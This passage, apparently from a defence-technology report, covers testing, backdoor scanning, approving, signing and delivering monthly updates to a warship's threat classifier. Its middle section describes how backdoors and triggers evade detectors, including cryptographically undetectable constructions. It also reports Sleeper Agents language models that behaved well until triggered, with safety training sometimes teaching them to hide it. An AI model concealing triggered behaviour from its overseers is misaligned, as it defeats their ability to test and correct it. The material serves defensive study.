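| A new role, such as triggering a weapon without an operator's check | Every test at full length, and a new legal and policy review |

Most monthly updates would fall in the first row, where computers can do nearly all the testing. Manual 5000.101 also calls for as much test automation as possible.

Small changes can still add up. If the rules let the miss rate for a missile rise by 0.1 percentage points with each monthly update, it could go from 1% to 4.6% in three years without any update breaking the rules. Testers should therefore compare each new model with the last version that went through full trials, as well as with the previous month's version.

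### Agreeing limits in advance

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a similar problem with software that reads scans or heart recordings. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation to make a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan instead. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

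Under the FDA's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance and deliver the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. An update that fails the agreed tests can't go ahead under the plan. The changes should also keep the device within its intended use.

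A plan for the frigate might let the trainers retrain the same network each month on recordings from the same sensors, and add two drone types a year. The pass marks could require 299 trials without a miss for each listed missile, and limit negative flips to 1% of the contacts that the old model got right. The update that fixed 250 errors and lost 150 correct answers would fail, because 150 is 1.6% of the 9,500 contacts that the old model got right. The trainers would have to try again even though accuracy had risen. Fixing the limits in advance also makes it harder for a hurried team to lower a pass mark after a disappointing result.

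The comparison with medicine has limits. Enemies, unlike tumours, may respond to new software, for example by changing their drones, so the navy will meet threats that its plan did not foresee. It also has to keep the pass marks secret, because an enemy who knew them could look for threats that the tests cover badly. Hospitals see patients with the same disease every day and can often confirm the diagnosis later, while a navy may have no recording of the missile it most fears.

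Refusing an update can also be more dangerous on a frigate than in a hospital. If a new version of a scan reader fails its tests, doctors can usually keep using the old one, which works as well as it did before. The frigate's old model may be unable to detect a drone that is already attacking ships. A naval plan therefore needs an emergency route that states which tests the navy may shorten and how soon it must complete them. Hegseth's memorandum is a partial precedent because it allows interim or time-limited approvals for counter-drone systems when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

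Finally, the FDA is independent of the companies whose plans it authorises, whereas a single naval organisation may write the plan, run the tests and need the ship at sea soon.

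## Looking for behaviour hidden in the model

A model with a backdoor will probably pass all the tests described so far, because the recorded and simulated contacts are unlikely to include its trigger.

Suppose that one contact in a million carries the trigger. The chance that at least one of 100,000 recorded contacts carries it is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 10%. For a protected set of 10,000 contacts, the chance is about 1%. If a test set did include one, the testers would see only one extra wrong answer. A model that is right 96% of the time makes about 4,000 mistakes on 100,000 contacts, so nobody would have a reason to single out the extra one.

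An enemy can choose a very rare trigger, such as a radio pulse that no aircraft sends until the day of an attack. IARPA (2024), the research agency of the American intelligence community, notes that a trigger can also be something that exists naturally but is present only when the adversary wants to manipulate the model. Engineers therefore need methods that search the model for a backdoor without waiting for the trigger to appear.

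### The TrojAI programme

In 2020, IARPA began testing such methods in a programme called TrojAI, named after "trojan", its word for a backdoor in a model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

For each of the programme's challenge rounds, evaluators trained a large collection of models, some clean and some with backdoors. One collection contained 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. Research teams used labelled examples to build detectors, then submitted the detectors to a server that held models the teams had not seen. Later rounds gave the teams fewer examples, in some cases only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

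The main measure was the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

A detector's detection rate depends on how many false alarms the user will accept, so the AUC alone does not determine it. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.93 catches about two-thirds of backdoored models when set to flag 5% of clean ones. To catch 90% at the same false-alarm rate, it would need an AUC of about 0.98.

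### Reconstructing the trigger

One way to find a backdoor is to work backwards from the wrong answer to the input that causes it. For a classifier of camera pictures, this would work as follows:

1. Engineers take a few hundred clean pictures of different contacts and choose one possible answer, such as "seabird".
2. Software searches for a single small change that makes the model answer "seabird" for nearly all of them. The calculation resembles training, except that it adjusts the picture and leaves the weights alone.
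3. The software repeats the search for every other answer.
4. Engineers compare the changes. If "seabird" needs only a small patch in one corner and every other answer needs changes to a fifth of the picture, the patch may be a trigger.

The small aircraft model from earlier sections shows why this works. Suppose poisoning had changed its weight for the radio pulse to −5. A missile at 500 knots and 100 feet scores 4.75 without the pulse and −0.25 with it, so the pulse silences the alarm. Without the pulse, the missile would have to slow to 25 knots or climb to 9,600 feet to silence it, so a search for the smallest change would find the pulse.

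Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's rounds, especially as the models grew larger. The best entries usually had an AUC above 0.9, but only 0.71 on models that detect malicious network traffic. The method needs a lot of computing power. It also assumes that the trigger is small and always the same, and it can fail when several triggers lead to the same answer or when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

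Researchers have since improved the method for language models. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested several ways of reconstructing two triggers, the word fragment "mb" and the phrase "Tell me seriously". Older methods found "mb" in only some models and did much worse than the paper's own method on the phrase. The new method's developers ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

### Inspecting the weights and internal activity

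Weight analysis looks for backdoors in a model's weights without running the model. Engineers train many clean models and many with deliberate backdoors, and summarise the weights of each, for example by their average, spread and largest values. They then train a simpler classifier on these summaries to tell the two groups apart. Some TrojAI teams fed the weights themselves into such a classifier.

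A network's units have no fixed order. Two networks can do the same calculation with their units arranged differently, so the 500th weight can have a different function in each. Sorting the weights by size removes this difference. On a set of small networks that classify handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. It lowered the AUC for models that engineers had adapted from a common starting model, probably because their units were already in the same order and sorting discarded that information.

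The table compares the best results of this linear weight analysis with the best results from trigger reconstruction in the same rounds.

| Models tested | AUC, weight analysis | AUC, trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Street-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a simulated world, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
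| Agents in a randomised world, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Neither method is always better, and on one set of object detectors weight analysis did little better than guessing, so a navy would have to test both on its own classifier. That would mean training the classifier a few hundred times, which takes little computing for a network with 12,705 weights. Reese and colleagues found that backdoors are easier to hide in a network with far more weights than its task requires, so a navy also has a security reason to keep the classifier no larger than necessary.

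In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, independent researcher Khilar (2026) reports a fixed rule that reads a language model's weights and names one of the word fragments in a backdoor's trigger. It succeeded for 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without any data or examples of poisoned models. Khilar warns that an attacker who knows the rule could adjust the weights to escape it, because it relies on their size. The rule also picks its answer from the model's vocabulary, which a radar classifier doesn't have.

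Engineers can also watch the values that pass between a model's layers as it runs. In one TrojAI experiment on language models, a simple test of these values detected an active backdoor with a median AUC of 0.993. But the researchers built the test from inputs that contained the trigger, so the method is more useful for blocking a known trigger than for finding a new one.

### Comparing a suspect model with trusted ones

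Detection becomes much easier when engineers have a clean earlier version of the model. They can subtract the old weights from the new ones and look for odd patterns in the difference. The example frigate's navy has a clean version to compare against every month, if last month's model was clean. The navy should also keep an older, thoroughly examined model for comparison, because a backdoor present in both monthly versions won't show up in the difference between them.

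Engineers who don't have a trusted version of the model can train "students", new models that copy the suspect model's answers to clean inputs. These inputs don't contain the trigger, so the students tend not to learn the backdoor, and their weights then differ from the suspect model's in ways a statistical test can detect. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods when few examples are available.

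### Where the detectors failed

Most TrojAI backdoors worked nearly every time, which made them easier to find. In one follow-up, evaluators tested four detectors that had scored perfectly on language models on new models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In a similar experiment on models that answer questions about a text, most detectors' scores fell very little. An enemy might be satisfied with a weak backdoor, since one that hid each drone only 40% of the time would still get about four in ten past the classifier.

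Detectors also tended to work best on the set of models their makers had tuned them for. Many were very sensitive to settings such as the length of training. A scanner that works on the frigate's classifier this year may therefore need retuning and retesting when the training procedure changes.

The detectors also flagged some clean models that had learned false shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". A ship's classifier might similarly learn to treat any contact over rough water as a seabird. Nobody would have planted this rule, but an enemy who discovered it could use it like a trigger.

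TrojAI covered images, text, simulated worlds and cyber security. Its rounds did not include radar, and its final report lists audio, the type of data most similar to sonar, among the gaps. The researchers also ran detectors on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, but a warship's classifier with a backdoor would not be in a public collection.

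### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods assume that a backdoor leaves some trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor need not leave one. They consider a customer who hires a dishonest company to train a classifier, and give two main ways to construct such a backdoor.

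The first uses a digital signature and works with any model. The company adds a hidden check for a valid signature in tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of each measurement. If the signature is there, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature. Unless they can forge one, a customer who can run the model but not look inside it cannot find an input on which it differs from the version without the check.

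The second construction also works against a customer who can read every weight and all the training data. The company trains honestly on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To tell these numbers from genuinely random ones, the customer would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no program can solve in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the model. The proof covers a method called random Fourier features, and a similar one covers simple networks with one hidden layer. Neither proof extends to the deeper networks that navies are likely to use, but nobody has shown that those networks are safe.

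Some backdoors may still be detectable despite this result. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning the training data would probably leave detectable traces. The signature construction might also be visible to someone who can inspect the weights, and it requires an input large enough to hold a signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long. The frigate's classifier has 20 inputs of 32 bits each, or 640 bits in total, so a signature would leave only 128 bits to describe the contact. A camera picture has plenty of room, but the enemy would have to control tiny details of what the camera records, despite spray and sensor noise.

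Three defences remain that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The first is to verify the training itself, which for the frigate requires someone other than the trainer to pick the random seed for each run. If the trainer picks it, a second team that repeats the run will reproduce the backdoor. The second is to add random noise to each input before it reaches the model, which can destroy a faint trigger. This fails if the attacker knows how much noise to expect and makes the trigger stronger. The third is to try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one.

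### Pruning and further training

To prune a model, engineers run clean recordings through it and delete the units that hardly ever respond, often retraining it briefly afterwards. In the small aircraft model, deleting the pulse weight removes the backdoor without changing any ordinary score.

TrojAI scored repairs to networks with hidden triggers by their "fidelity", which is the share of the attack's success that a repair removes multiplied by the share of normal accuracy that it preserves. If a repair cut an attack's success from 100% to 20% and lowered accuracy from 96% to 84%, its fidelity would be 0.8 × 0.875, or 0.70. On image classifiers, simple pruning scored only 0.52. The triggers still worked 24% of the time, and pruning reduced the accuracy of models that never had a trigger to 51%.

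Pruning could be especially harmful on a warship. A unit in the network that responds only to a rare missile looks idle in a test on fishing boats and airliners, so pruning might remove the frigate's ability to recognise that missile. NCSC-NZ recommends pruning and further training to reduce some attacks, but warns that they often make the model perform worse.

A more successful repair in the same round corrected the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing the weights. It cut the attacks' success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean models at 98%. But it had learned from a collection of known backdoored models and needed 300 clean reference pictures. In another experiment, attacks succeeded more often when the reference pictures came from a different setting. For large language models, the best repair listed in the final report scored only 0.52.

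Further training on clean data slowly weakened one backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but other backdoors last longer. Reese and colleagues describe *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which language models behaved well until a trigger appeared, such as a statement that the year was 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Training meant to provoke and correct it sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor built from signatures can survive the usual method of further training.

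TrojAI's final report concludes that complete removal of a backdoor is still unsolved. It considers repair partly because large models are expensive and their owners are reluctant to discard them. The frigate's classifier is cheap to train, so the navy should discard a backdoored version and retrain from older weights that it trusts. It must first find out how the backdoor got in, because if a poisoned recording caused it and is still in the archive, the new model will learn the same behaviour.

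### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 0.1% of updates are compromised, and that a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean updates. In 100,000 updates, the results would be:

| | Compromised | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%. Clean updates are so much more common than compromised ones that even a small false-alarm rate produces most of the alarms. Over 360 updates, the example frigate would have about 18 false alarms, one every twenty months, and on average 0.3 real ones. The false alarms would probably come in clusters, since a natural trojan in one month's model is likely to be in the next month's too.

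The scanner is still useful. When it raises no alarm, the chance that an update is compromised falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. If three people spent a week on each false alarm, this would take 54 person-weeks over thirty years, which is little work for catching nine out of ten backdoors.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on what else the navy knows. If it has just learned that an intruder had access to the training computers, it might put the chance of a compromise at 20% before scanning. An alarm from the same scanner would then have an 82% chance of being real.

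A better scanner would help, but its accuracy would be hard to prove. For half of all alarms to be real, the scanner could flag at most 0.09% of clean updates. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, engineers would have to scan about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. They could train that many small classifiers, but not that many large image models.

### Acting on an alarm

Since most alarms are false, the team needs a routine that separates them from the real ones within a few days:

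1. The testers hold the update, and the ship keeps its present model. They preserve the file and the logs and tell as few people as possible, because an insider might destroy evidence.
2. They scan the model again with a different kind of method. If weight analysis raised the alarm, they try to reconstruct a trigger.
3. If they find a possible trigger, they try it on the suspect model, on last month's model and on one that another team trained from different recordings. If all three fail, the cause is probably a natural trojan. If only the suspect fails, tampering is more likely.
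4. They repeat the training from the stored record, with the same seed, and compare the hashes. They also search the archive for recordings that contain the trigger.

A natural trojan still needs fixing, usually by adding recordings in which the misleading feature appears with the correct label. If the evidence suggests tampering, the team should also examine earlier updates and every other ship that uses the model.

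The team will often find nothing. If the second method is as accurate as the first, makes independent errors and raises no alarm, the chance of a compromise falls from 1.8% to about 0.19%, roughly twice what it was before any scan. The release authority should decide in advance whether that is low enough, so that nobody has to argue about it under pressure.

An alarm should not automatically block an urgent update, because a 1.8% chance of a backdoor may be less dangerous than keeping a model that misses a new drone. Automatic blocking would also let an enemy keep a good update off the ship by provoking a false alarm.

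After ten false alarms in a row, the staff will be tempted to approve the eleventh flagged model without investigating. To counter this, the navy could have a separate team secretly add a deliberately backdoored model to the queue once a year, to test whether the scanner flags it and whether anyone investigates. That model would need its own safeguards, such as a hash that the signing system always refuses, in case nobody catches it.

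## Approving and signing an update

After the tests and scans, somebody has to decide whether the example frigate's new classifier goes to sea. The ship's present model misses the drone almost every time, but the evidence for a new one is never complete. Suppose the new model recognised all 20 drone recordings that the testers had held back. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Suppose also that a scanner raised an alarm that a second method did not confirm, which leaves a 0.19% chance of a backdoor. Whoever approves the update accepts both risks on behalf of a crew that cannot check them.

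### The evidence file

The release authority needs a file that connects each reason for trusting the model to the evidence for it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the American military, organises such a file around explicit claims, with evidence that ranges from the provenance of the training data to reports of cybersecurity tests. The frigate's file could contain five claims:

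| Claim | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| The training data is what its labels say | Hashes, provenance, notes on the hand-checked drone recordings | Data steward |
| Nobody is known to have tampered with the model | Training record, result of the repeated run, scans and how the team resolved each alarm | Security engineer from outside the training team |
| The model meets its pass marks | Results and number of trials for each class, negative flips | Lead tester |
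| The update will help a crew at sea | List of contacts on which the model does worse, urgency of the threat | Serving officer from the fleet |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The other four statements, and a list of what nobody tested | Risk owner |

The risk owner should be one named person, senior enough to refuse the update and not responsible for delivering it on time.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single signature is inadequate when several organisations contribute to a model, because each has to answer for its own part. Separate signatures also help investigators see which statement was false, but they can cause delays. If four specialists must sign and each is absent 10% of the time, at least one is missing 34% of the time (1 − 0.9^4). If each has a deputy who is absent just as often,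 the figure falls to about 4%.

The file must also contain the hash of the weights. Without it, somebody could attach a good model's test results to a bad model.

### American and British rules

Before software may run on the Pentagon's networks, an official normally has to review its security and grant an authorisation to operate. In *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*, a February 2022 memorandum, the Department of Defense acknowledged that its organisations focused on obtaining this authorisation and did too little monitoring afterwards. The memorandum set out conditions for a continuing authorisation, which has no expiry date as long as the organisation keeps its risks under control.

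According to the Department of Defense's *cATO Evaluation Criteria*, assessors examine an organisation's processes, its teams' skills and the platform on which it builds software. The organisation sends its case to the department's deputy chief information officer for cybersecurity. Once approved, the organisation can release new software within agreed limits without applying for approval each time. The department's *Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* focuses on application software, so a naval programme would have to show that retrained model weights fit within the same limits.

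The rules for this authorisation are changing. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that a new five-phase scheme replaces the older Risk Management Framework. Yet in July 2026 the Pentagon still listed both the older framework and the 2022 memorandum among its policies. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, described the overhaul as under way, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. Continuing authorisation therefore still appears to be in force.

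The new scheme keeps it and also lets a watch officer disconnect a system that poses a high risk, according to the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*. That power is sensible for an office network, but using it on a frigate under attack could take away the classifier when the crew needs it most, so the captain should decide whether to disconnect.

Britain's main rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually called JSP 936. The November 2024 version appears to be the latest, and the ministry has promised a review at least every two years. Each use of AI receives a rating based on the risk that remains after precautions. Decisions on "critical" uses go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally to ministers. Decisions on "major" uses go to a defence-wide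 committee, and the part of the ministry that runs the project can handle "moderate" and "minor" ones.

After retraining, testers must check both old and new behaviour, and the risk owner must have access to the model's known errors and weaknesses. When a system passes from development into service, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each of the ministry's main organisations has nominated such an officer.

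| | American continuing authorisation | British JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials approve | An organisation and its way of producing software | A particular use of AI |
| Main concern | Cybersecurity | Ethics, safety, performance and security |
| Who approves | Deputy chief information officer for cybersecurity | Depends on the risk, up to ministers |
| After a routine change | The organisation may release it within agreed limits | Testers check old and new behaviour, and the risk owner reviews known weaknesses |

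An organisation could satisfy the American criteria and still release a secure model that mistakes missiles for birds. The frigate would also need the operational tests that other American rules require. JSP 936 covers performance but leaves each organisation to design its own procedure for modifications. The classifier would probably need high-level approval, because the directive gives special attention to AI used with weapons. No minister can examine 360 updates, so the ministry could approve a plan once, delegate the monthly releases and take the decision back when a change alters the overall risk. The directive already requires a new risk assessment in that case.

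Many of the tools that JSP 936 relies on are unfinished, so the ministry calls it an "aiming point" in its cover note. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that JSP 936's requirements to monitor a model's performance, and to show after each modification that it still behaves acceptably, have not yet become concrete contract terms. A supplier might therefore not have to provide evidence for the frigate's two-hundredth update. Neither country's general rules specify which officer signs an update to a warship's combat system.

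### From hashes to a signature

Once the risk owner has accepted the risk, the release authority signs the update:

1. A computer without a network connection calculates the hash of every file: the weights, the code, the settings and the evidence file.
2. It lists the hashes in the manifest, along with each file's size and the type of ship the update is for.
3. It hashes the manifest, so that one short value stands for the whole update.
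4. The signers compare this value with one from a second computer and sign it with their secret keys. Each key stays inside a small device that can use it but will not reveal it.
5. The frigate's computer checks the signatures with the matching public keys, which the navy installed in port.
6. It hashes each file it has received and compares the result with the manifest. If a single bit has changed, it refuses the update.
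7. It loads the model.

The evidence file can stay ashore because its pass marks would be useful to an enemy. The file's hash in the manifest still proves which version the signers had.

A toy version of RSA, a common type of signature, shows why a public key can check a signature without being able to create one. The navy multiplies two prime numbers, 2 and 11, to get 22. From the primes it derives a public number, 3, and a secret number, 7. Suppose the manifest's hash is 4. The signer raises it to the power of the secret number and keeps the remainder after division by 22:

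4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

The signature is 16. The frigate knows only 22 and the public number, 3:

16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If somebody alters a file and the hash becomes 5, the check fails. A forger would need the secret number, which anyone can work out after splitting 22 into 2 and 11. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which existing computers cannot split. (A later section deals with signature methods that become breakable during the ship's life.)

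The frigate's computer has to check and load the same copy of the weights. If it checks the file on a disk and then reads the file again to load it, an intruder can swap the file in between. Spoczynski and Melara worry about this gap in large models, because an ordinary processor can take several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes before the data moves to the graphics processor that runs the model. They propose hashing the weights on the graphics processor instead. For a 51-kilobyte file, the computer can read the weights into memory once, hash that copy and load it.

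A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key endorsed exactly this manifest, but not that the model is any good or that the signer acted freely. Suppose an enemy stages drone flights that analysts mislabel as seabirds. The recorder signs genuine recordings, the engineers train on them honestly, and the model passes its tests because they contain the same mistake. The release authority signs the update, and the frigate accepts a poisoned model even though every signature along the way is valid.

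Spoczynski and Melara likewise warn that checks on the model alone may miss poisoned training data. They want a cryptographic link between a model and its training data, which the hashes in the evidence file provide.

### Joint approval

A single signer is an obvious target for bribery, blackmail or theft. Suppose instead that three people hold keys, and the frigate accepts an update only if two of them have signed. If each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that an enemy controls at least two keys is:

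3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

The first term is the chance that exactly two signers are compromised, counting the three possible pairs, and the second is the chance that all three are. The same formula gives the chance of a delay. If each signer is absent 10% of the time, too few are available in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of cases. That would delay about 10 of the frigate's 360 updates, compared with 36 for a single signer.

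| Signatures required | Enemy controls enough keys | Too few signers available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |

Three of five is better than two of three on both counts, but the navy has to find, vet and train two more people.

Joint approval can also keep control with the government. The White House's June 2026 memorandum directs American agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that their personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If releasing an update requires two of three keys, a supplier could release one alone only if it held at least two.

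The figures in the table hold only if the signers are compromised independently. Suppose a quarter of each signer's 2% risk comes from a shared cause, such as a flaw in the model of signing device that all three use. An enemy who exploits it gets all three keys at once. The chance of controlling at least two keys is then about 0.57%, nearly five times the chance without a shared cause. Adding more signers who use the same model could not bring it below 0.5%.

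Signers who use separate devices can still fail for the same reason. If one compromised computer supplies the hash that all of them sign, three honest people will approve a malicious file. If they report to the same admiral, one order may persuade them all to ignore a failed test. Each may also assume that the others have read the evidence file. The navy should give them devices from different manufacturers, put them under different commanders and have each signer calculate the hash on a separate machine. It should also stagger their leave so that they are not all away at once.

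### Separate keys for separate jobs

A valid signature does not prove that an update is current. An attacker who blocks this month's update can keep offering last month's, which is still validly signed, and the crew will believe they have the latest model. The Update Framework, an open specification that grew out of university research on software updates, deals with this and other attacks by dividing the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

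| Role | What it signs | How often, for the frigate | Attack it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Yearly, or after a theft | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The manifest | Monthly | A forged or altered model |
| Snapshot | The list of current manifests, with their versions and hashes | Whenever a manifest changes | A mixture of files from different releases |
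| Timestamp | A short notice that names the latest snapshot and soon expires | Daily | An old release presented as the latest |

The three people who approve updates would hold the targets keys. The snapshot role matters when separate teams release parts of the combat system, because an attacker could otherwise combine incompatible versions. Suppose the new classifier and the new threat-ranking software both use kilometres, but the old ranking software uses nautical miles. An attacker who combined the new classifier with the old ranking software would make every threat seem almost twice as far away, even though both files had valid signatures.

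The timestamp key must be kept on a connected computer that signs a notice every day, so it is the easiest key to steal. A thief with only this key could hide new updates from the frigate but could not create one. If he also had the snapshot key, he could offer the frigate genuine files that were never released together. He would need two targets keys as well to install a forged model.

Anyone with enough root keys could replace all the other keys, so the navy should keep the root keys offline in separate safes and perhaps require signatures from three of five. If a targets key is stolen, the root holders sign a new list of trusted keys without it, but the frigate still trusts the stolen key until that list arrives.

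### Updates during radio silence

Timestamps work well for a computer that is always online. If a notice is valid for seven days and no new one arrives, the computer warns its owner that something is wrong. A frigate may keep radio silence for 60 days to avoid revealing its position. Its notice expires after the first week, and for the other 53 days the crew can't tell whether the navy has released nothing, an enemy has blocked an update or the ship is out of contact. If the warning stays on for 53 days of every such patrol, the crew will soon ignore it.

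Notices valid for 90 days would stop these false warnings, but an attacker could hide three monthly updates before anyone noticed. The navy could instead issue a longer notice only for a planned patrol and return to seven-day notices afterwards. The crew would know that the model might be out of date during the patrol.

A ship under radio silence usually stops transmitting but may still be able to receive. A notice needs only a few hundred bytes, so the navy could include it in a one-way broadcast to the whole fleet. If the notice names release 148 and the frigate has release 147, the crew knows that it is missing an update and can plan to collect it. If jamming or a broken antenna kept the ship from receiving the broadcast, the crew still wouldn't know whether it had the latest release.

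An expired notice should never switch the classifier off, because the model already aboard works as well as it did the day before the notice expired. Expiry is a reason to suspect the next update. The computer needs a trustworthy clock to judge whether a notice has expired, because an enemy who can fake satellite navigation signals may be able to set back an ordinary clock on the ship.

### The dispute over speed

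All these checks take time. Governments disagree about how much time is justified, and sometimes a single government's policies conflict. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) declares that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It lists security authorisation, testing and certification as possible blockers, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

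The strategy sets a target of deploying AI vendors' latest models across the department within 30 days of their public release. This sets no deadline for the frigate, because the strategy does not mention combat-system classifiers and the frigate's model would never be publicly released. The waivers might affect the frigate more, because the strategy directs the whole department to remove obstacles to fielding AI.

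Supporters of faster updates have good reasons. James Day and Justin Fanelli, two leaders of the Department of the Navy, cite Ukraine and the Red Sea in Breaking Defense's *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software* to argue that an advantage can disappear in weeks, days or hours. They write that the Navy now sends updates over the air to combat systems at sea, and that programmes report how long each update takes to deliver and certify. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) likewise warns that Britain will lose its advantage unless it adopts AI faster than its adversaries.

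Supporters of caution reply that retraining produces a new model. The NSA and its partners consider verification necessary whenever new data enters a model. JSP 936 warns that continual software releases can let hidden faults build up, because developers start the next version before testers have finished examining the last. The directive forbids any use of AI where the evidence is too uncertain. Even the White House, which wants faster adoption, ordered agencies in June to prepare standard test methods for AI in national security.

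The two sides would need to agree on estimates like the following, which are invented. Suppose the new drone has a 1% chance of attacking the frigate in any week, and the frigate is 25 percentage points more likely to be lost in such an attack if it still has the old model. Each week of delay then adds 0.25 percentage points to the chance of losing the ship. Suppose also that another week of tests would catch a serious flaw in 1% of updates, and that such a flaw would have a 10% chance of sinking the ship. Skipping the tests adds only 0.1 points, so the navy should release the update at once. If the weekly chance of attack is only 0.1%, waiting adds 0.025 points and the navy should finish the tests.

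In GovCIO Media's *DOD Expands DevSecOps to Accelerate Software Deployment*, an official says that engineers can change the F-35's software in an hour or two, but the change takes two years to reach production. *Outpaced*, a study from CSET at Georgetown University, finds that the first half of the American approval process wastes the most time and that reformers have done little to change it. If an update spends five days in tests and 50 in queues, eliminating the tests would shorten the total by less than a tenth.

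A navy could therefore shorten the queues first, by fixing the pass marks in advance and letting software assemble the evidence file. It should be more careful about letting software sign the update. If a computer signs everything that passes the automated tests, an intruder who controls that computer no longer needs to corrupt a human signer. Two people with a complete file can sign within minutes, so the navy would gain little by dropping the second signature, even in an emergency.

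## Delivering and installing an update at sea

The example frigate's signed update is small, with 51 kilobytes of weights, some settings and a manifest. But the ship may be on the other side of the world, with a poor satellite link or none, and its crew may be too busy to install it.

### From discs to over-the-air delivery

American engineers used to carry software to ships on CDs or tapes, often flying to wherever the ship was, according to *DevSecOps*, an account by NIWC Pacific, one of the U.S. Navy's software centres. They then spent weeks aboard loading and testing the new version before the crew accepted it. NIWC Pacific now sends command-and-control software over the air, with little or no help from engineers on board.

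Day and Fanelli write in Breaking Defense that the Navy first used over-the-air delivery for email and other office systems, and now uses it for combat systems such as radar, sonar and weapons. They name no ship that has received such an update and do not mention learned models. Lockheed Martin's *Three hard lessons about speed from the Red Sea* (2025), a sponsored article, claims that crews in the Red Sea installed over-the-air Aegis updates themselves for the first time, and that one update was certified and in use within days of the need arising. *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026) reports an admiral's statement that the Navy has also sent a new counter-drone capability to ships already under way.

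A manager at the supplier Leidos said in Breaking Defense's *Navy selects Leidos, Defense Unicorns to test software prototypes for ships* (2026) that people still carry discs aboard at the pier to load the vast majority of applications on ships' general networks. He was not describing combat systems, and Leidos hopes to sell the Navy a replacement for the discs. Defense Unicorns (2026) announced in July that its rival prototype was due to move from the laboratory to trials aboard ships.

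A link that delivers updates to a combat system also gives an attacker a new way into it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, reported in *Aegis Modernization Program* that it had too little data to judge how well current versions of Aegis would survive a cyberattack.

### The Red Sea feedback cycle

The best-documented case of fast delivery began in October 2023, when Houthi forces in Yemen started attacking ships in the Red Sea. McLane (2025), who commanded the U.S. Navy's surface forces, explains in *Status of the Force Address as delivered* how they learned from each battle. After a battle, the ship sent its data over the air to analysts at Dahlgren, Virginia, who worked around the clock and returned feedback within 48 hours. Previously, somebody had to remove tapes from the ship in port and send them to Dahlgren.

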